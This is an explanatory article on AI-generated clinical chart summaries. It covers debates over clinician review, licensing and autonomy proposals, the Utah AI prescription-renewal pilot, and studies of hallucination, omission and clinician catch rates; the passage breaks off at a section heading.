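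Some physicians now go further and argue that human review could make care worse. An August 2026 JAMA essay claims that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors is likely to lower its performance, Medical Economics reports. This can happen when a physician overrides a correct answer. Such mistakes seem less likely with chart summaries than with diagnoses, because she can usually settle a disagreement about a dose or a scan by checking the record. She could still introduce an error into a summary by relying on a faulty memory or an outdated note.

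Existing research doesn't establish whether clinician review helps or hurts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of clinicians working with LLMs. Some results favoured the combination, but the estimates were so imprecise that the combination could do better or worse in a new setting. Wachter, who helped start this line of criticism, also wants the value of a human in the loop tested. For chart review, that means running the same task with and without the clinician's check and counting the errors that remain, including omissions and any errors the clinician introduced. A hospital that drops the check because clinicians miss too much still has to show that patients do no worse without it.

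## The case for letting some chart tasks run without case-by-case checking

Supporters of this third view accept that condition but argue that hospitals should compare the tool with the review a chart would otherwise get. On a busy ward, that may be two minutes of a clinician's time, or no review at all. Critics tend to compare unchecked AI output with the work of a careful clinician who has read the whole chart. If no one was going to open the knee-replacement patient's 2019 letter, a tool that found nine in ten such letters would make patients like her safer even if no one checked its output, as long as staff kept asking about allergies as before.

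PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes widespread underdiagnosis and undertreatment of high blood pressure and mental illness in the US, which it attributes partly to a lack of capacity. Alon Bergman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the number of clinicians limits how much AI can achieve by helping them. In his view, capacity grows only if AI handles "a defined slice of care with little or no human supervision." Requiring a clinician to check every output would prevent this.

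Supporters also want the amount of checking to depend on the task and on how well the tool has performed it. A wrongly flagged chart wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a wrong dose can injure a patient. Fixed tasks are also easier to test. Shah and colleagues write that no set of benchmarks can anticipate everything people will ask in a chat window, but a hospital can test a fixed task against a set of records with answers agreed on by experts. The case for dropping individual checks is therefore much stronger for a screening tool than for a tool that answers open questions about a chart.

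Some people would go much further. The August JAMA essay on whether human correction makes AI worse, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five tasks on which AI already rivals or outperforms physicians, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. None of the five is specifically about reading charts. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, so some of them have a commercial interest in the answer. A hospital can let software sort charts without accepting the essay's argument.

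### Stanford's screening tools

Stanford had seven automated ChatEHR tools in routine use when Shah and colleagues wrote their paper. Each applies a fixed set of instructions to the same kinds of data for many patients. One looks for patients who might suit hospice care, and another looks for surgical patients who might benefit from co-management, in which internal medicine doctors share their care. Others look for infections after surgery or for patients who could move to a unit for less severely ill people.

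The transfer tool replaces 120 daily chart reviews that took case managers only about two minutes each. Reviews that quick probably missed some suitable patients too. To show that the tool does better, a hospital would need to know how many the case managers missed.

Stanford builds a reference set for each new tool and reruns the test whenever the underlying model changes. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same records to see whether the data still arrive intact, a check that might have caught Saint-Luc's missing pathology results. Once a tool is running, clinicians can record whether they agree with its output.

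Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's flags and 77.9% of the co-management tool's. Both figures probably date from late 2025, and Shah and colleagues do not say which model produced either one. A clinician counted as agreeing if the patient "may be (or may become)" suitable for a consultation, which is a generous standard. Of the patients clinicians confirmed for hospice, 20% were referred for inpatient hospice care. The co-management service saw 50% of the patients confirmed for it. Patients' wishes or a shortage of places could explain why some confirmed patients went no further, so these rates do not measure the tools' accuracy either.

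An agreement rate of this kind is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are suitable. It doesn't measure the tool's sensitivity, the share of all suitable patients whom it flags. Raising one often lowers the other, because a tool that flags only the most obvious patients will be right nearly every time but will miss the other suitable patients.

By contrast, the Stanford team built its infection tool to flag generously and aims for reviewers to confirm an infection in only 10% of flagged cases. Reviewers then spend most of their time on patients without infections, but the tool should miss fewer patients who have one. A tool with a 10% agreement rate could therefore be safer for screening than one with an 81% rate.

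### The charts nobody opens

In an invented ward with 120 patients, a tool reads every chart overnight and flags 21 people who might be suited to hospice care. A palliative care doctor reviews those 21 and agrees about 17 (81%). Nobody reviews the other 99 charts for this purpose. The table shows two possibilities for what they contain.

| | If the screen is good | If the screen is poor |
|---|---|---|
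| Patients flagged | 21 | 21 |
| Flags the doctor agrees with | 17 | 17 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 81% |
| Suitable patients among the 99 unflagged | 1 | 17 |
| Share of all suitable patients found | 94% | 50% |

The doctor's morning would be identical in both cases. She could review flagged patients for years without learning which kind of tool she had.

To find out, the hospital could pick 20 of the 99 unflagged charts at random and ask a clinician to read them in full. She would expect to find three or four missed patients if the screen were poor, and the chance of finding none would be under 2%, compared with about four in five if the screen were good.

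One sample of 20 charts with no missed patients is only mildly reassuring, because even if the tool had missed 12 patients, the sample would contain none of them about one time in 18. The hospital would do better to read 20 unflagged charts every week. After 15 weeks it would have read 300, and if none contained a missed patient, it could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of unflagged charts belonged to missed patients. This estimate uses the statistician's "rule of three", under which the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* checks with no failures. At 15 minutes a chart, the work would take five hours a week.

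Rare problems need much larger samples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 operations lead to infections, and a tool flags 180 charts, including 18 of the 20 with infections. The other two are among the 820 unflagged charts, and a random sample of 100 of those would miss both about three times in four. The hospital could also check whether the tool had flagged patients who later returned with infected wounds. This takes little work, but it finds only the misses in patients who come back.

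Stanford also adds clinicians' verdicts on the tools' output to its reference sets. If those verdicts cover only flagged patients, the sets will gradually fill with the kinds of patients the tools already find. A tool could then score better against the sets while still missing as many patients on the ward. Adding the sampled unflagged charts would correct for this.

The harm from a miss depends on whether doctors still consider hospice themselves. If they do, a patient the tool fails to flag is no worse off than she would have been without it, but she may be worse off if her doctors have come to assume that the tool would have flagged her.

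### Licensing AI as if it were a clinician

Medicine already lets people work without case-by-case checking once they have proved themselves. A new doctor passes exams, works under supervision and then sees patients alone, within limits. Several groups want a similar path for AI.

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out one version in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 2026), which concerns AI that makes care decisions "without per-case clinician review." Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic for a supervised period, like a doctor's residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined set of tasks in that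 setting, renewable every year or two.

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. An AI there might take a patient's history and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician and would hand serious cases to a human. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would certify such systems, and its certification would bind the states.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) is an earlier proposal to license AI. It says that independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch" and gives more room to supervised use. A licence would specify the functions an AI could perform, the patients it could serve and how much autonomy it had. According to a Penn LDI summary, accredited health systems would run the supervised pilots. Each hospital's AI committee would then decide which licensed functions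 to allow locally, and could switch the model off if its results fell below set thresholds. An accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), called the idea "a clever thought experiment."

The two camps disagree about exams. Bressman wrote in 2026 that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark because a model can do very well on test questions and still invent facts or give different answers on different days. He is probably right, since an exam that nearly every leading model can pass would not help a regulator choose between them. If so, nearly all the useful evidence in Bergman's plan would come from the supervised period.

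For chart tools, the most useful part of these proposals is permission from the hospital itself. A licensing exam tests medical knowledge, so it would miss a local problem like Saint-Luc's indexing fault. Bergman calls local validation nonnegotiable, citing an Epic sepsis prediction model whose good results in the vendor's reports did not guarantee good results elsewhere. A hospital could permit a tool to screen patients for hospice on particular wards, set a maximum miss rate, and withdraw permission if sampling showed that the tool exceeded it.

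A licensing law could also make an AI tool's autonomy hard to withdraw. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, distinguishes informational AI from autonomous AI and preventive care from critical care. It would create a board for autonomous practice but require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricted what AI may do. If a tool started to perform badly, a minority of the board could block a tighter rule.

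### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-known attempt to remove the clinician's prior approval is in Utah, where an AI service called Doctronic has let patients renew some prescriptions since January 2026. It tests the same idea of earning autonomy in stages, although it is not a chart-review tool. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

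The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of physician review in the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Physicians first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally review only a random sample. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello counts this phased review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. It says physicians check the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much less thorough check.

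The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the arrangement at any time for any reason. It also requires monthly reports of how often physicians agree with both the AI's approvals and its refusals. Stanford's published agreement rates are less complete because they cover only the patients a tool selected.

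About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so there was no evidence yet of what happens without prior approval. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. If the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, never lower it, because it applied only to cases the first physician had not approved. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more, but that would change the tool the physicians had been testing.

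Nonalgorithmic cites later figures for January to September from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data.

If physicians checked 250 renewals in the first phase and found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83, by the rule of three. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about one in 400. Whether that is good enough depends on the medicine and on how often physicians make the same mistake.

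Utah is adding other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. One pilot lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne, though *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) says doctors must still review every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes another pilot in physical therapy after childbirth.

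### What opponents say

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to halt the Doctronic pilot. The board's head says its members learned of the pilot from the news, and Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it is a doctor. The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that it was safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That defence is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't apply to the third, in which most renewals would go out without a physician seeing them.

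A more fundamental worry is that the AI and its reviewers may lack the same information. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in public materials to show that Doctronic can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some medicines on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers write. A physician who judges a renewal using only the information the AI gathered can make the same mistake.

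Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of record access against the information clinicians currently have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is fair, but it needs a measured error rate for ordinary renewals. Otherwise, poor existing practice could be used to justify a poor tool. Chart-screening software has an advantage here because it does read the record, although it can still miss anything the hospital failed to load.

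Bressman supports licensing but objects to the order of Utah's steps. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he complains that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance after launch. Supporters of Utah's approach can reply that a reviewed first phase is a form of testing and that some faults appear only in real use. Those replies don't answer his objection to companies setting their own benchmarks. A hospital would avoid most of the problems he describes if it set its own maximum miss rate before switching on a screening tool.

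Autonomy also makes responsibility harder to assign. The same JAMA Internal Medicine researchers report that Doctronic's terms of service deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms could make those remedies hard to use. Under Bressman and colleagues' licensing plan, the supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for tightly supervised AI, and developers would become liable as it gained autonomy. A developer that wanted clinicians to stop checking its tool would have to pay for more of the tool's mistakes.

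## How often AI summaries are wrong and how much the errors matter

All three views depend on how often summaries are wrong, and published estimates vary widely. Researchers have reported hallucinations in 42% of summaries from one tool, 11.79% of facts from another and 1.47% of sentences from a third. The tools and tasks differ, but some of the gap comes from counting errors per summary, per fact or per sentence.

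### Two studies from 2025

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues at UCSF (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits, chosen at random from 2012 to 2023. They found no errors in 33% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, only 10% of summaries were free of errors.

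Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, which covers what should happen next. Omissions were most common in the history of the patient's complaint and the physical examination findings. The team scored each error's potential for harm on a scale up to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) describes CREOLA, a method for sorting errors by type, comparing successive versions of a tool and estimating the harm each error could do. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, the London company whose software they tested. The software summarised consultations, which are shorter and tidier than a chart. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 configurations of it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI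 in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

### From sentences to whole summaries

If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence summary contains none is 0.9853²⁰, or about 74%. About 26% of 20-sentence summaries would therefore contain at least one hallucination.

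The notes in the CREOLA study were longer than that. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report that there were 450 notes, which means about 29 sentences each. At that length, the share of notes with at least one hallucination rises to about 35%. If each of the roughly 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, the share would have been 42%, the same as GPT-4's in the UCSF study. The match is a coincidence, but someone who saw only "1.47%" and "42%" might have concluded that one tool was nearly 30 times worse than the other.

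An omitted fact has no sentence in the note, so the omission rate must be a share of what the note could have included, such as the sentences spoken in the consultation. The 3.45% and 1.47% rates therefore have different denominators and can't be added to give a total error rate.

### Summaries in daily use

Shah and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the errors in 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote for Stanford staff between September and December 2025. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. In 447 summaries from the July pilot, the averages were 0.74 and 1.75. The published figures combine results from ChatEHR's several models.

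Half of the 719 ChatEHR summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half averaged at least 3.7. If the errors were spread randomly at the same overall rate, only about a third of the summaries would have had one or none. ChatEHR's errors therefore cluster in certain summaries, perhaps because some summaries are longer and some records messier. If other tools' errors cluster too, fewer than 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain a hallucination, but those that did would often contain several.

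The Stanford team reviewed errors from the pilot and mostly found events in the wrong order, mixed-up numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the overall plan. One error was confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem.

Other teams have found similar faults. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, two of 31 summaries of calls about heart attack patients listed events in the wrong order. Several times, the model reported that a patient had received a drug that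 the referring physician had only considered or had ready. A receiving team that believed this might never give the drug.

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues found a much higher error rate when they evaluated Epic's IP Insights at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York. Their August 2026 paper covers 706 summaries, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). Detection software split 671 of them into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. Each summary averaged about 60 facts, with seven flagged as hallucinations, which is ten times ChatEHR's count.

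Some of that gap may come from the detection software. The team validated it against physicians on only five summaries, containing 295 facts, and its results differed from theirs on about nine facts. If every difference had been a false alarm, the true rate would be nearer 9%, which is still high.

IP Insights also used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be unfair because notes repeat one another, but the tool could easily have left out an old letter from another hospital. The team also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% had the same meaning. Two physicians who requested a summary of the same chart could therefore read different accounts of the patient. Even so, 45.9% of surveyed clinicians were comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

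### Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot

MedAgentBrief, another Stanford tool, had more reassuring results. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how it drafts hospital-course summaries. A model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then works through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source. Finally, it looks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations.

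Eleven hospitalists, physicians who care for hospital inpatients, tried an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries for ten weeks from August 2025. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. The physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought 88 of the 100 could not have caused harm even if left unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators decided that it posed no risk.

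Stanford announced that the summaries were safe, but 100 ratings are limited evidence for that conclusion. By the rule of three, finding no severe harm in 100 summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The physicians also rated 88 of the 219 summaries they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not used, so the sample probably left out many of the worst drafts.

The omissions mostly concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the summary mentioned but did not stress enough. The investigators wrote that physicians could identify these omissions during review, but this was bound to be true because the physicians had reported the omissions themselves. The physicians' impressions of how much time the tool saved were also unreliable. Nearly a third estimated that it saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, while the measured saving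 was 2.9 minutes and could have been due to chance.

### Newer models still leave things out

Omissions were also the main complaint at UC San Diego, where ten physicians tested an early version of Epic's chart-summary tool in August and September 2024. Kahl and colleagues analysed their comments on 147 summaries and found 46 about missing information and five about hallucinations. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens. In one case, this limited a summary to two notes. Newer models accept far more text, but that would not prevent every omission, because one summary left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment even though the model had been given the note that mentioned it.

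*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1, on invented patient records. The models almost never hallucinated, but even with the best prompts they left out 45% to 62% of relevant findings from summaries of the whole patient, and 47% to 79% from summaries aimed at a particular specialty. Stronger models have since replaced GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1, so these rates may already be out of date.

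A summary has to leave out most of the chart, so any omission rate depends on which findings the researchers think belong in it. Clinicians often disagree about this. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84.

### How clinicians' own summaries compare

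Clinicians' summaries also contain errors. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than 15 years of research showing that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late.

Two studies counted the same kinds of errors in AI and physician documents. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), UCSF physicians checked summaries of 100 hospital stays against the notes, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written each summary. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (2026) covers a more specialised document, the record of a senior physician's first ward round for a patient with acute poisoning.

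| Average errors per document | GPT-4 Turbo (UCSF) | Physicians (UCSF) | GPT-5.1 (poisoning) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (poisoning) | Physicians (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.1 each made about 60% to 70% more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for over 80% of the difference for both models. GPT-5.1 is about two years newer, but the similar results don't show that models have stopped improving, because the documents and reviewers differed too much between the two comparisons.

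Physicians hallucinated about as often as the models did. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may have been true, because physicians can include things they know that nobody had recorded.

AI summaries did better than clinicians' in a larger study at Imperial College London, even though the study used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Goldsmith and colleagues generated AI summaries for 645 hospital stays and used the clinicians' own summaries for another 649. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries rated them without knowing which were AI-generated. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

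The AI summaries also had lower harm ratings. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI's clinical summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

Imperial's prompt may be part of the explanation. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes how the team developed a prompt with junior doctors in an earlier study using GPT-4. The doctors rejected 20 of 43 summaries in the first round and seven of 39 in the second, although by then they could also approve a summary subject to minor changes. In the final test, they rejected one of nine. The larger study may also have been an easier test because half of its patients stayed no more than three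 days, while the average stay in the earlier study was 15 days. Another possible reason is that Imperial's clinicians wrote weaker summaries than UCSF's.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Epic's drafting tool, running on GPT-4o, wrote the AI versions. Blinded clinicians rated the two versions about equally correct but found the AI's less complete. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

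At NYU Langone, residents edited AI and physician summaries of 100 admissions from December 2023, with three minutes for each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*). Senior physicians then judged the edited AI summaries more complete than the edited physician summaries, but found more hallucinations in the AI summaries.

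These comparisons cover documents that a clinician would otherwise write. None of the studies measured how much a physician misses when skimming the chart, which is often the alternative to a pre-visit summary.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table below lists only hallucination results, but the researchers counted them in different ways and checked them against different sources.

| Source | Model | Result | Checked against |
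|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | 42% of summaries | Record of the emergency visit |
| Pimenta | 18 configurations | 1.47% of sentences | The consultation |
| Shah and colleagues | Several | 0.73 per summary | Passages from the record, by an LLM |
| Yesil Science | Not named | 11.79% of facts | The chart, by software |
| TechTarget | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% of summaries | What the treating physicians noticed |
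| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | None noted | No access to the full record |

The Dutch reviewers did not have the patients' full records, so they could notice only statements that looked implausible. They would have had no reason to question the knee-replacement patient's normal echocardiogram. Their result therefore does not show that GPT-4o hallucinated less than the tools in the other rows.

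The two Stanford results are from the same year but are also hard to compare, because the errors were counted differently. Grading software checked every passage of ChatEHR's summaries, while MedAgentBrief's figure depends on busy physicians reporting the errors they notice. ChatEHR averaged 0.73 hallucinations per summary. If these had fallen at random, about half of its summaries would have contained at least one, whereas physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of MedAgentBrief's. MedAgentBrief may well also be more accurate, since it has a step for removing unsupported claims.

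Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In the study of calls about heart attack patients, the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, from the patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis. Reviewers called this a hallucination because nobody had said it on the call, but they did not consider it inaccurate. When a summary described a patient's severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate, Kahl and colleagues counted the error as a hallucination, whereas Shah and colleagues would have called it an inaccuracy.

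A hospital choosing between two tools would need to run both on the same charts, with the same reviewers and the same definition of an error.

### How much harm the errors could do

How dangerous a tool is depends on how harmful its errors are as well as how many it makes. In the UCSF discharge study, errors by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians were about equally harmful on average (1.35 and 1.34 on a scale of 0 to 7). GPT-4 Turbo made more errors, so its summaries had a higher overall harm score, 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both overall scores are below 1, the level for emotional distress or inconvenience.

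A few errors can be dangerous even when the average score is low. Six of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, the level that indicates possible permanent harm. Ten of those 11 errors were omissions, so eliminating hallucinations would leave nearly all of these errors in place. At a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day, six such errors per 100 summaries would mean three a day before anyone checked them, and the physicians' rate would mean two or three.

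Doctors may also approve a summary that they consider potentially harmful. At Imperial, they approved 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes or none, but gave 26.2% a harm score of 3 or more for the clinical summary. At least 18% were therefore in both groups. Someone still has to correct a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, even when a minor change may be enough to fix it.

All these scores are reviewers' guesses about what could happen, because a reviewer who sees only the summary doesn't know how it will be used. Suppose the knee-replacement patient's surgeon reads in the summary that she takes 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day when she takes 5 mg twice a day. The error may do no harm if he only wants to know whether she needs to stop a blood thinner before surgery, but she could have a stroke if he copies the dose into her discharge prescription.

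The scales differ too. Shah and colleagues instructed their grading model to rate each summary's potential harm from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning death, but do not report the scores. A 3 on that scale means moderate harm and would not be equivalent to a 3 out of 7. None of these studies followed patients to find out whether errors in AI summaries injured them.

### When the record itself is wrong

Most of these studies measured whether a summary matched the record, but the record can be wrong. Suppose the knee-replacement patient's cardiologist reduced her apixaban from 5 mg to 2.5 mg by phone last month, and nobody updated her medication list. These studies would count a summary that gave 5 mg as correct and the summary that gave 2.5 mg as inaccurate, even though 2.5 mg happened to be her actual dose.

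Errors copied from the chart could be as common as the errors that researchers count. These studies did not measure how often the charts were wrong. If, for illustration, 2% of the facts in a chart were wrong, a summary that repeated 30 facts would contain an average of 0.6 copied errors. That is close to ChatEHR's 0.73 hallucinations per summary, but checking the summary against the chart would not reveal the copied errors.

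A better model could help when two parts of the record disagree. If the cardiologist had written a letter about the new dose, the model could report both doses and point out the conflict. But it couldn't detect a change mentioned only in a phone call. An anaesthetist who followed a link from the summary to the medication list would see 5 mg in both places, and would have to ask the patient or the cardiologist for the real dose.

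## What clinicians catch and miss when they check AI drafts

Most of those error rates describe drafts that nobody had checked. The next reader sees the errors that remain after a clinician has read and signed the draft. To count them, researchers have to keep the model's original text, compare it with the signed version, and check the patient's record to find errors that were left uncorrected.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

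Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial at one hospital that produced such a count. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff prepared the conventional documents from standard templates. For the other group, an open-weight model, which Yesil does not name, wrote a draft on the hospital's own computers, and a clinician could edit it before signing.

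The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts. Almost a quarter of the original participants were missing from the analysis, which weakens the comparison between the groups but matters less for studying what clinicians did with the drafts. The AI drafts made no measurable difference to the main outcome, which was how closely a family's understanding at follow-up matched the record (−0.01, 95% CI −0.12 to 0.10).

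Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed most of the unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected few of the abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Catch rate | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% | 16 |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 55% | 20 |

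The drafts averaged 0.76 of these errors each, and the signed documents averaged 0.34, or about one error for every three children. The catch rates are imprecise because there were only 22 errors of each type. The 95% range is roughly 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is hard to spot. Suppose an old note in the knee-replacement patient's chart reads "PE 2017", meaning a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the model writes "pulmonary embolism in 2017", a blood clot in the lung. The patient takes apixaban, which doctors also prescribe for clots, so the sentence looks right. An anaesthetist who follows a link to the source will find "PE 2017" and may also take it to mean pulmonary embolism. If the model had invented the embolism, the anaesthetist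 would have found no matching line in the chart.

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* also lists mistakes with abbreviations and terminology among five types of clinically relevant error in psychiatric notes that an LLM had rewritten in everyday language.

The trial's reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. However, only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so by the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors in AI-drafted records could still be about 5%.

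The catch rate may be low because clinicians overlooked the 16 wrong expansions, or because they noticed some of them and left them alone because they didn't matter. Yesil takes the first view and describes clinicians as skimming past plausible text. That seems likely for most of the 16, but the edits alone don't show whether clinicians noticed the errors they left in place.

### Why the number of edits does not measure safety

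Clinicians edited 48 drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors were still there after signing, so the edit rate alone could mislead a manager about how carefully they checked. The 24 errors they corrected were in at most 24 drafts, so they must have edited at least 24 of the 48 for other reasons, such as wording or missing details.

Physicians can spend more total time on edits for convenience than on edits for safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI-drafted messages. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most editing time each, but scheduling changes were so common that they took the most time in total. A hospital that tracked total editing time would therefore mostly be measuring how well the model handled appointments.

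Yesil recommends that hospitals use software to compare unedited drafts with final records. This would show what clinicians changed, but a wrong expansion that nobody edited would be identical in both versions. Someone would still have to check the text against the original notes to find it.

An edit can also make a document worse, because clinicians sometimes delete things that were true and useful.

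### When editing makes a draft less complete

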